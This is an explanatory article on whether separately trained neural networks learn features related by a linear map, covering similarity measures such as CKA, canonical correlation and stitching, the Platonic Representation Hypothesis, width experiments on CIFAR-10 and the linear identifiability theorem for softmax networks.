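# Network depth, capacity and the linear alignment of features across neural networks

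## What it means for two networks to share features up to a linear map

An artificial neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a category or the next word. It computes the output in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers. Nobody chooses what those numbers stand for. Training starts from random settings and adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Two networks that start from different random settings end up with different numbers inside, yet they often perform equally well. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have studied how far such networks learn the same features, often by testing whether a linear map can turn the numbers inside one network into those inside the other. Larger networks sometimes match more closely under this test than smaller ones, and researchers disagree about why.

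### Layers, representations and capacity

Each stage of a network's computation is a layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a composition f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1 of L layers. A typical layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero). Each number that comes out is the activation of one unit. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, a unit is a "channel" that applies the same weights at every position in the image.

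A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input. For N inputs and a layer of D units, these vectors form a matrix with N rows, one per input, and D columns, one per unit. Comparing two networks means comparing two such matrices for the same inputs.

Network depth, L, is the number of layers. Width, D, is the number of units in a layer, and so the dimension of its representation. Layer position is how far through the network a layer lies, as a fraction of the depth. Papers often call layer position "depth" too, which causes confusion.

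Capacity is the range of functions a network can learn, and adding depth or width raises it. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, varied both in ResNets, a family of image classifiers, by adding layers or channels to each section of the network. They also kept the architecture fixed and removed training images, and found that this produced the same internal changes as enlarging the network. Those changes depended on relative capacity, which is capacity compared with the size and difficulty of the training set. A network with excess capacity for a small set of simple images may have none for a million photographs.

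### Why single units need not match

Comparing two networks unit by unit can fail because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 96 units therefore has 96! equivalent orderings, roughly 10^150, and only the random initialisation favours one over another.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested whether trained networks differ only in the order of their units. They trained four copies of a network modelled on AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random starts and reached nearly identical accuracies, from 58.65% to 58.84%. Li and colleagues matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most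 strongly. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

Reordering one network's units is not enough to match them to another's. One explanation Li and colleagues offered is that networks use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one network covers the variety of human faces with six units and another with five, a one-to-one matching must leave a unit unmatched, although the two groups can express the same distinctions. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Fairly good predictions needed an average of only 4.7 of the 96 units in the first layer and 2.5 of the 256 in the second. They concluded that networks share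 low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular axes along which the units lie. The evidence is good only for the first two layers. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks differed there or the fitting procedure had failed.

### Why a linear map is the natural test

The next layer first computes the weighted sums XW, where X is the matrix of activations and W is the matrix of that layer's weights. If an invertible linear map A changes the activations to XA, changing the weights to A⁻¹W leaves these sums the same, because (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW. The layer's bias terms can absorb a constant shift in the activations in the same way. The rest of the network works equally well with either representation, so there is a good case for counting the two as the same.

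In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) raised two objections to treating representations as equivalent when they differ only by a linear map. First, training is sensitive to linear maps even if the finished network is not. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most, and a linear map can change those directions. Second, when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison, a linear map can in general carry its representation exactly onto any other, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the two are related. Fitting the map on some inputs and scoring it on new ones avoids this second problem.

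Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, fitted three kinds of map between image classifiers that differed in their random starts: reorderings of the units, rotations (including reflections), and unrestricted linear maps. Rotations did nearly as well as unrestricted maps. Reorderings did worse, though still well above chance. They then rotated one network's axes at random before looking for the best reordering. In VGG19, a convolutional network, this lowered the score of the best-matched layer from 0.80 to 0.56, so convolutional networks share some of their axes. In vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and mix information between them, the random rotation made no detectable difference. A unit-by-unit comparison would therefore make transformers look less alike than they are, and a linear map avoids that error.

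### How researchers measure the match

In the formulas below, X and Y are the representations of the same N inputs in networks A and B, with the mean of each column subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

**Linear fit.** Find the matrix M that best predicts Y from X by least squares, and report the share of variance that it explains:

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XM‖² / ‖Y‖²

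A score of 1 means the prediction is perfect, and a score of 0 means it is no better than guessing the average. The score can fall below 0 on new inputs. It also depends on direction, because A may predict B better than B predicts A.

**Mapped accuracy.** The last step of most classifiers is itself linear. Write network B as C_B f_B(x), where f_B(x) is the representation just before the classifier and C_B is the classifier's weight matrix. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, fitted a linear map M from f_A to f_B on 1.3 million images, without using the labels, and measured the accuracy of

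C_B M f_A(x)

which is A's features passing through B's classifier. They included the constant term by appending a 1 to every feature vector. The result is easy to interpret, since it comes in the same percentages as ordinary accuracy, although it can be high while the features differ in directions that the classifier does not use.

**Stitching** applies the same idea at any layer. An input passes through the early layers of A, then a map S, then the later layers of B. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of finding S: least squares, as above, and training S on the task so that the combined network gives the right outputs. Between two ResNets with different random starts, task training kept accuracy close to that of the original network at nearly every layer, while accuracy with least squares collapsed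 at several layers. Least squares tests whether S can reproduce B's activations from A's. Task training tests only whether B's later layers can use what A computes, which is a weaker requirement.

**Canonical correlation.** Find a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible, then a further pair uncorrelated with the one before, and so on, until the narrower layer (with p units) has no directions left. With ρ_i for the correlation of the i-th pair, a common summary is

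R²_CCA = (ρ_1² + … + ρ_p²) / p

Every direction counts equally here, including directions in which the activations barely vary and which may be mostly noise.

**Linear CKA.** Centered kernel alignment fits no map at all. It takes the N × N table of similarities between inputs in each network, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and asks how closely the two tables agree. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced it as a measure for neural networks, showed that for linear similarities it reduces to

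CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the directions of greatest variance. They supported it with a simple check. Given ten copies of a ten-layer network, a good measure should find that layer 4 of one copy resembles layer 4 of another more than it resembles layer 5. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and the canonical correlation summary above 10.6%. That is a strong point in favour of CKA for telling layers apart. It is a weaker one for judging linear alignment, because nearby layers may well carry much the same linearly available information. *Dogs aren’t Cars* adds a different complaint: CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual inputs, and when the test images span many categories, the categories dominate the score.

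**Mutual nearest neighbours.** For each input i, list its k nearest neighbours in network A, S_A(i), and in network B, S_B(i), and average the overlap:

m = (1/N) Σ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, with k = 10 on 1,000 images. They had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They argued that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The nearest-neighbour score depends heavily on k. With 10 neighbours out of 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations overlap by about 1%, but *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score rises trivially to 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set.

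What separates these measures is the set of differences to which each is blind.

| Measure | Differences that leave the score unchanged |
|---|---|
| R², predicting B from A | Any invertible linear map of A; rotation and uniform scaling of B |
| Mapped accuracy | Any invertible linear map of A; errors in directions that B's classifier does not use |
| Stitching, trained on the task | Any invertible linear map of A; errors that B's later layers do not pass on to the output |
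| Canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map of either network |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling of either network |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Rotation, uniform scaling, and any distortion that keeps each input's k neighbours the same |

Several of these scores also change with layer width and the number of inputs, which matters when comparing large networks.

### A worked example

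Suppose the inputs are pictures of a dial with one hand, and the hand's angle t is uniformly distributed from −π to π. Network A has a single unit with activation t. Network B has two units, with activations cos t and sin t. Both hold the same information, because each network's activations can be computed from the other's.

A linear map from A can only produce a·t + c. Since t, cos t and sin t all average zero, the best constant is zero, and the quality of the fit depends on the covariance with t. For cos t the covariance is the average of t·cos t, which takes opposite values at t and −t and so averages to zero. The map explains none of cos t. For sin t the covariance is

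(1/2π) ∫ t sin t dt = 1

with the integral running from −π to π. The variance of t is π²/3 and that of sin t is 1/2, so

R² = 1² / (π²/3 × 1/2) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

The map explains about 61% of the variance of sin t. Since B's two units have equal variance, this is about 30% of B's total variance.

Now take a network C with two units, 2cos t + sin t and cos t + sin t. C is B multiplied by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which is invertible because its determinant is 1, so the linear fit is perfect in both directions. Subtracting C's second unit from its first gives back cos t, and doubling the second and subtracting the first gives back sin t.

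| Measure | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| R², first network predicting second | 0.30 | 1 |
| R², second network predicting first | 0.61 | 1 |
| Canonical correlation, mean square | 0.61 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (1,000 evenly spaced angles, k = 10) | 0.997 | 1 |

Linear CKA between B and C is only 0.72, although each is an exact linear function of the other. The matrix relating them stretches one direction about seven times as much as another, and this unequal stretching lowers CKA. The mutual nearest-neighbour score between A and B is almost 1, although no linear map can recover cos t from A. The score is high because going from B to A cuts a circle open and lays it flat, which changes the neighbours of only the few inputs near the cut.

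Real networks produce the same kind of disagreement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank alignment tests by strength and show that a pair of networks can pass one test and fail a stricter one. For instance, if every distance between inputs changes but the order of the distances stays the same, neighbour overlap does not change, while CKA can fall. They conclude that several disputes about whether networks converge arose because researchers used tests of different strength. Much of the evidence on network size consists of CKA or nearest-neighbour scores, which do not directly measure how well a linear map fits.

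### Linear features, linear alignment and layer position

A linear feature is a property of the input that can be read from a weighted sum of activations. In the dial example, "the hand points to the right" is a linear feature of B, since it holds exactly when cos t is positive. It is not a linear feature of A, because it holds for a band of values in the middle of the range, which no single threshold on t can pick out. The usual way to look for linear features is to train a linear classifier on one layer's activations. Kornblith and colleagues did this at every layer of several convolutional networks. In the shallower networks, the classifier's accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer, while in a network eight times deeper it stopped rising less than halfway through. Because this experiment needs only one network, its result does not show that any other network has the same features.

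If a linear map predicts network B's representation exactly from network A's, then every linear feature of B is also a linear feature of A. If the map is b = Ma + d, and some property z is linear in B, so that z = w·b + e, then substituting gives z = (Mᵀw)·a + (w·d + e), which is a weighted sum of A's activations plus a constant. But finding one shared linear feature, or even a hundred, does not establish that the representations align. For example, two networks can both separate dogs from cats with a weighted sum and differ in everything else they represent.

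When papers describe alignment as "decreasing with depth", depth means a layer's position in the network. Kapoor and colleagues report that two copies of the same network align most closely in the earliest layers and progressively less in later ones, though scores stay above 0.5. Part of this decrease has little to do with learning, because early layers compute something close to a linear function of the image even before training, and two untrained networks already align fairly well there. Training raised the average rotation-based score by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half.

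None of this answers the question about depth, which is whether two 50-layer networks align better than two 18-layer networks. Answering it requires comparing layers at the same relative position. The ninth layer is halfway through an 18-layer network but less than a fifth of the way through a 50-layer one. Early layers align well in all networks, so comparing ninth layers would make the deeper pair look better aligned just because its ninth layer is relatively earlier. Comparing the last layer before the classifier in each network avoids this problem.

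## The case that greater capacity makes networks alike

The best-known argument that larger networks learn the same features is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of the world, even when they differ in architecture, training objective, and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, networks recover more and more of the world behind them.

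Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence: network capacity, the number of tasks a network must solve, and a bias in training toward simple solutions. The capacity argument depends on the other two.

### The capacity argument, premise by premise

Training searches a set F of functions for one with low error on the training data, sometimes with a penalty for complexity:

minimise, over f in F: (average of L(f, x) over the training data) + R(f)

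Here L(f, x) is the error on example x and R(f) is the penalty. The architecture fixes F, and more capacity means a larger F. The argument has three premises:

1. One representation is best for the task, whatever the architecture.
2. A larger F is more likely to contain that representation, or something close to it.
3. If F contains it, training finds it.

If all three hold, two small networks may learn different approximations of the best solution because neither can express it, while two large networks learn the same solution.

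A small linear example shows how this could work. Suppose each input has 100 uncorrelated properties of equal variance, and a network with one hidden layer of D linear units must report four of them. With D = 2, the hidden layer can represent only a two-dimensional subspace of the four properties, and every such subspace gives the same error. If two trained networks each represent a random one, their mean squared canonical correlation averages 2/4 = 0.5. With D = 4, both networks represent all four properties, so each hidden layer is an exact linear function of the other. For untrained networks, which mix all 100 properties at random, the average is only D/100.

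| Width of the hidden layer | Trained networks | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 8, spare units carry other properties at random | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 8, spare units repeat the useful properties | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Up to width 4, the example fits the capacity argument. At width 8, the layer has four spare dimensions. If they keep whatever the random initialization put there, the score drops to (4 + 4 × 4/96)/8 ≈ 0.52. If they only repeat the useful properties, the layer still has just four distinct directions and the match stays perfect. Extra capacity therefore makes networks more alike until the best solution fits, and beyond that width something other than capacity has to keep them alike.

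The premise that a best representation exists is the most demanding of the three. It can be true only up to an invertible linear map. Huh and colleagues worked out one case in which it holds. In contrastive learning, a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the inner product of two representations is

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

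The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. If a and b each occur 10% of the time and occur together 5% of the time, it is log(0.05/0.01) = log 5 ≈ 1.6. It depends only on the data, so two networks that both reach the optimum have the same inner products, apart from the constant, which disappears when the mean is subtracted. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a linear map takes one network's representation exactly onto the other's.

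This result assumes that the world consists of discrete events, and that every observation corresponds to exactly one event and loses no information about it. Photographs and captions don't meet the second condition. Huh and colleagues note that words may not fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to put in a picture. They suggest a weaker version, in which the information that two inputs share and the capacity of each network both limit how closely the representations can align.

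Whether a shared solution exists also depends on the data. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five identical networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Some groups learned the true labels and others learned randomly shuffled labels. All of them fitted the training set almost perfectly, but in the later layers the networks trained on true labels resembled each other much more than those trained on shuffled labels. Capacity was the same in both cases, so it does not explain the difference. Shuffled labels have no pattern to discover, and each network memorised them in its own way.

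The premise about larger function sets is close to true by construction. A wide network can imitate a narrow one by setting some weights to zero, and a deep network can imitate a shallow one if its extra layers pass their input along unchanged. Adding units and adding layers both enlarge F, so depth has no special role in the argument. The argument predicts that two 50-layer networks will align better than two 18-layer networks only if the extra layers enlarge F enough to include the best solution, and extra width that did the same should improve alignment just as much.

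Training does not always find the best solution a network could compute. Kornblith and colleagues trained convolutional networks of four depths on CIFAR-10. Mean accuracy was 93.9% with 10 layers, 94.8% with 18, 93.7% with 34 and 91.3% with 66. The 66-layer network could in principle compute anything the 10-layer network could, yet training left it with a worse solution. More than half of its layers had nearly the same representation as the last layer, a pattern that Nguyen and colleagues later called block structure. ResNets, whose shortcut connections make it easy for a layer to pass its input along, did not have this problem.

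Networks that train successfully may still learn different representations. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same architecture and varied the learning rate, which sets how large a step each update takes. The networks reached similar training loss, but their representations fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, so if one best representation was available to all of them, most did not find it.

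### More tasks and simpler solutions

The argument from tasks is that each task a network must solve rules out some representations, so networks that solve more tasks have fewer possible representations. Huh and colleagues count training examples as constraints too, and they point out that predicting the next word of a text amounts to a large collection of tasks. However, even a small set of remaining representations could include some that are very different from each other.

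Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the idea in a small artificial world made from the map coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Transformers learned to answer geometric questions about the cities, such as how far apart two of them are or whether two line segments cross. The models saw city codes and answers but never the coordinates. Park trained models on one, two or three of these tasks and compared only models that had no task in common. CKA between the models rose sharply from one task to two. With three tasks, it levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6 but was still rising in layer 3.

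This is good evidence for the argument from tasks, because the single-task models were already accurate, so better performance doesn't explain the rise. It is also evidence that networks can become more alike without added capacity, since Park kept the architecture the same. Park describes the result as partial support for the Platonic hypothesis, which also predicts convergence between architectures. All the tasks also used the same two coordinates per city, and real tasks may have less in common.

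The argument from simplicity concerns the spare units in the example above. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, some of them needlessly complicated. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend towards simple fits, and that this tendency strengthens as networks get bigger. It comes partly from explicit penalties, such as weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, and partly from the training procedure itself. It can make networks converge only if it does strengthen with size and the simplest solution is roughly unique.

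The capacity argument needs this support. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that when two networks compute the same function, widening them increases the range of possible similarity scores between their internal representations, up to a fixed limit. The proof covers a family of networks that includes the common kind whose units replace negative numbers with zero. An added unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, for example, can respond to anything without changing the output. The theorem concerns which representations are possible, not which ones training produces, so if wide networks do turn out alike, something in training must make them so.

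### The evidence from 78 vision models

Huh and colleagues tested convergence on 78 existing vision models. They measured each model's capability with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a set of 19 image classification tasks ranging from everyday photographs to specialised and structured images. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the model's representation, using at most 10,000 images. A model counted as solving a task if its score was at least 80% of the best among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and used 1,000 photographs of places to measure the average overlap of nearest neighbours within each group.

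Huh and colleagues found that models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another. Most of the other similarity measures they tried ranked the pairs of models in much the same order.

The finding is about capability, though, and it is weak evidence about capacity. The 78 models break down as follows:

- 49 were ResNet-18s, trained on 49 different image collections, many of them synthetic
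- 12 were ResNet-50s, of which 11 had learned from different image collections and one was untrained
- 17 were vision transformers, from tiny to giant, with several training objectives

The networks in the largest group all have the same depth and width but differ in their training data, and some were trained on computer-generated patterns rather than photographs. A network trained on such patterns will probably solve few of the benchmark tasks, and there is little reason to expect it to resemble a network trained on a different set of patterns. Capacity varies mainly among the transformers, which also differ in training data and objective. A trend across all 78 networks could therefore appear even if size had no effect.

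Comparing language models with vision models raises a similar problem. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision transformers and the images' captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. They then tested whether images with nearby representations in a vision model had captions with nearby representations in a language model. They also scored each language model by how well it predicted web text. Language models that predicted text better aligned more closely with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Longer and more detailed captions also raised the alignment, which fits the idea that the information shared by an image and its caption limits how closely the models can align.

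The highest score was 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment, with noise accounting for the rest, or poor alignment, with most of the difference unexplained. The better language models were also generally larger, and the model families were trained on different text, so this test doesn't separate the effects of capability, size and data either.

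For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues scored every combination of layers and kept the highest score, which gave deeper networks more chances at a high one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this and for width, and finds that convergence remains in local neighbourhoods but largely disappears in measures of global similarity.

### Experiments that varied only width

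A better test of capacity is to train networks of several sizes on the same data and compare those of the same size with each other. Between 2018 and 2021, three teams did this on CIFAR-10 by varying the networks' width.

Morcos and colleagues used convolutional networks with 11 convolutional layers. They multiplied the width of every layer by factors from 0.25 to 7, which took the last of these layers from 128 channels to 3,584, and trained five networks at each width. Their measure was a version of canonical correlation that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity:

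distance = 1 − (α_1 ρ_1 + … + α_c ρ_c)

where the ρ_i are the canonical correlations and the weights α_i add up to 1. Between the narrowest and the widest networks, the average distance between copies fell from about 0.47 to about 0.28.

Two controls make this result more convincing. Because canonical correlation depends on the number of units, Morcos and colleagues compared a random 128 channels from the last layer at every width. They expected this sampling, if it had any effect, to make the wide networks look less alike. They also measured the same networks before training, when the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 as width increased. The drop after training was nearly five times as large, so most of the trend came from what the networks learned. Ordinary distances between activations showed no trend with width, which suggests that the wide networks shared features up to a linear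 map rather than unit by unit.

Morcos and colleagues offered two explanations, both slightly different from the argument Huh and colleagues made later. The first is the "lottery ticket" idea, that a large network starts with many small sub-networks and training mostly develops a lucky one. Larger networks are more likely to contain the same lucky sub-network. The second is statistical. In very wide networks, each unit behaves like a random draw from one distribution, and two large samples from the same distribution resemble each other more than two small ones do. This explanation should also apply to untrained networks, where the trend was slight, so it can't account for most of the effect.

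Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test with linear CKA. They trained ten copies at each width of a network with eight convolutional layers and compared them on the CIFAR-10 test images. As width increased, CKA between copies approached 1. Early layers needed fewer channels than late layers to come close to 1. This fits the capacity argument if early layers compute simpler features, such as edges, and so need fewer units to compute them fully.

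Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network, which fits this case less well. If every narrow network were the ideal representation plus its own independent error, and the widest network were close to the ideal, then two narrow networks with a similarity of r would each have a similarity of about √r to the widest one. Since √r is larger than r (0.8 compared with 0.64, for example), narrow networks would be more similar to the widest network than to each other. The finding was the opposite, so narrow networks seem to share something that wide ones lack, and not to differ from the ideal only by independent errors. CKA is itself sensitive to width, which may explain part of this.

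Csiszárik and colleagues stitched copies of a 20-layer ResNet together at one, two, three and four times the standard width, training the stitching map on the task. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy relative to the second network was already very high at standard width, so it had little room to improve and rose only slightly as the networks got wider. Some of that gain may reflect a more flexible map, because the map grew from 4,160 parameters when joining layers of 64 channels to 65,792 when joining layers of 256.

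Wider networks were more alike in all three experiments, and the measures differ enough that a flaw in one is unlikely to explain all the results. The experiments don't show that capacity is the direct cause, because none of them matched the networks for accuracy. In the study by Morcos and colleagues, the correlation between test accuracy and the distance between copies was −0.96. In the stitching study, average accuracy rose with width from 91.95% to 94.77%.

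Higher accuracy alone forces networks to agree more. Two networks that each classify 91.95% of images correctly must give the same answer on at least 83.9% of them, and at 94.77% accuracy the minimum is 89.5%. The representation just before the classifier has to reflect those answers, so better performance would make late layers somewhat more similar however the networks achieved it. The capacity argument could still hold if capacity works through accuracy, since a network closer to the best solution is also more accurate. But then capacity should make no difference between equally accurate networks, and these experiments can't test that.

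All three also widened networks without varying their depth, and they used a small set of easy images, for which even a modest network has plenty of capacity.

### Size comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer work partly confirms the trend. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) comes closest to a replication. It compares small classifiers with layers of 16 to 256 units, and the wider ones learned more similar representations. The other recent comparisons use larger models and change depth and width together.

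Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, tested whether size improves a linear fit. They used 16 vision models from five families, with 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and images of the same 16,384 astronomical objects from two sky surveys. For each model, they measured how many of an object's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both surveys. They then fitted a linear map from one survey's representations to the other's and measured the neighbour overlap again on objects not used in the fit.

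The map raised the average overlap from 0.022 to 0.042, where chance is 0.003. This gain was greater in larger models in all five families. It grew by about 0.007 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models have wider representations, which give a linear map more dimensions to use, so Hoy and colleagues repeated the analysis with every representation reduced to 256 dimensions. The effect remained and was slightly larger.

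This suggests that raw neighbour overlap, the measure behind most of the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, can miss part of the effect of size on linear alignment. Even with the map, though, the two surveys had on average less than half a neighbour in common out of ten. About 5% of the map's directions were typically enough to recover 90% of the improvement, so the shared part is a small part of the representation. The effect was weaker when mapping in the opposite direction, and was reversed in one family. Each score also compares two sets of images within a single model, so the study doesn't show that separately trained networks become easier to map onto each other.

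*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) removes differences in training data, one of the confounds in the work of Huh and colleagues, by comparing language models trained on the same text. It covers three families with different architectures, Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4, from 70 million to about 3 billion parameters, all of which split the text into words and word fragments in the same way. Neighbour overlap between families rose with size, with rank correlations of 0.57, 0.87 and 0.51 for the three pairings. The overlap reached more than 0.7, against a chance level of 0.01. However, the study keeps only the best-matching pair of layers, which favours deeper models, and larger models in these families also predict text better.

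The same study found that networks with highly aligned representations can still differ greatly in ability. When models with about 2.8 billion parameters had to retrieve facts from early in a long text, Pythia got 34.5% right, Mamba 5% and RWKV-4 none.

Shi and colleagues fixed the layer position in advance, so deeper models gained no advantage from having more layers to choose from. They compared five sizes of BLOOMZ, a family of language models, with vision models, using a test based on the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. The trend with size was −0.16 halfway through the network and 0.57 at the last layer. After correction for multiple tests, even the last-layer trend was compatible with chance (p = 0.23). They concluded that whether a size trend appears depends jointly on the model family, the layer and how researchers process the activations before comparing them.

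## Why depth might make features linear

Even if larger networks do learn the same features, that alone does not explain why the features of two networks should be linearly related. In the dial example, networks A and B held the same information, yet no linear map could recover cos t from A's single unit. To explain the linear relation, researchers have offered a theorem about the last layer, an account of how a network changes its representation layer by layer, and several informal arguments. Most of these explanations give depth no special role.

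### Equal predictions imply a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that two networks with the same predictions must have linearly related features, under certain conditions. The theorem applies to networks that end in a softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

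Here f(x) is the M-dimensional representation just before the output, and g(y) is the vector of output weights for class y. The sum runs over all classes y′, and each score f(x)·g(y) is a logit. Most image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, whose classes are the words and word fragments that could come next.

The proof has four steps. Suppose one network has features f and class vectors g, another has f* and g*, and both give the same probabilities for every input.

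1. Pick two classes, a and b, and divide the probability of a by the probability of b. The sums cancel, and the logarithm of what remains is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).
2. The other network gives the same ratio, so (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g*(a) − g*(b))·f*(x).
3. Do this for M pairs of classes and stack the differences as the columns of two M × M matrices, L and L*. Then Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x).
4. If L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L*ᵀf*(x). The matrix in front of f*(x) is the same for every input, so it is a linear map from one network's features to the other's.

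The last step requires M pairs of classes whose difference vectors are linearly independent. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition and assume it for both networks, which makes the map invertible.

Suppose two networks sort images into three classes using two-dimensional features. Network A has class vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network B has (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). If both give an image the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the log ratios against the first class are log 2 ≈ 0.69 and log 7 ≈ 1.95. A's features must then be (0.69, 1.95). B's features (b₁, b₂) must satisfy b₁ + b₂ = 0.69 and 2b₂ = 1.95, which gives (−0.28, 0.97). For any other image to which both networks give the same probabilities, A's features are again (b₁ + b₂, 2b₂).

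The linearity comes from the output layer. Log ratios of probabilities are linear functions of the last features, so two networks that agree on enough of these ratios have features that differ only by a change of coordinates. The theorem treats f as an arbitrary function, so it doesn't depend on depth. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that the two networks can have different architectures and any number of hidden layers, provided they have the same classes and the same number of features. The theorem would then apply to a 3-layer network and a 300-layer network if their predictions matched.

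The theorem also applies only to the last layer, because the earlier layers don't feed directly into a softmax. Two networks could compute the same final features in quite different ways.

It also does not explain why a network has any particular linear feature. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes the work of Roeder and colleagues, which relates two learned representations to each other, from theory that relates a learned representation to the true variables behind the data. In *All or None* (2024), Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, some linear properties hold either in all language models with the same predictions or in none of them. One such property is that a weighted sum of features separates English text from other text. The result explains why all these models would have the property if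 one of them does.

### How much of the representation the theorem covers

With K classes, there are only K − 1 independent differences between class vectors, since every other difference is a combination of those that involve the first class. The diversity condition therefore requires K ≥ M + 1.

ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 classes, which give at most 999 independent differences. The last representation of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, so the theorem leaves at least 1,049 of them unconstrained. Adding any function of the image to the features in those directions does not change any probability ratio. One network could store the brightness of the background there and another the angle of the camera, and their predictions would still be identical.

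Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to this situation. They proved that two models have the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their features that affect the output. The rest can differ in any way, linear or not. The two models can also have different numbers of features, but the number of dimensions that affect the output must be the same in both, because it depends only on the predictions.

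For two ResNet-50s with identical predictions, at most 999 canonical correlations are certain to equal 1, so the guaranteed minimum for the mean squared canonical correlation is at most 999/2,048, or about 0.49. Mapped accuracy would still equal the second network's own accuracy, because it depends only on the directions the theorem fixes.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker for the deeper standard ResNets because their last layers are wider. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have 512 features in the last layer, below the limit of 999, so the theorem can cover all of them. ResNet-50 and the deeper versions have 2,048, so it cannot cover all of them. Language models rarely exceed their limit. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 and at most a few thousand features.

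### Where capacity comes in

The theorem's conclusion doesn't mention capacity, but capacity helps to meet its main condition, that two networks give the same probabilities. If both networks have enough capacity to represent the true probabilities, and training finds the best solution, then both give the true probabilities. Marconato and colleagues make this argument and give two reasons why it may fail in practice. A fixed number of features limits which probabilities a model can express. A softmax also gives every possible text a probability above zero, while some sequences never occur in real text.

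This fills a gap in the capacity argument, which depends on the best representation being unique up to a linear map. For softmax networks, the best predictions are unique, so the theorem implies that the features producing them are unique up to a linear map, at least in the directions that affect the output.

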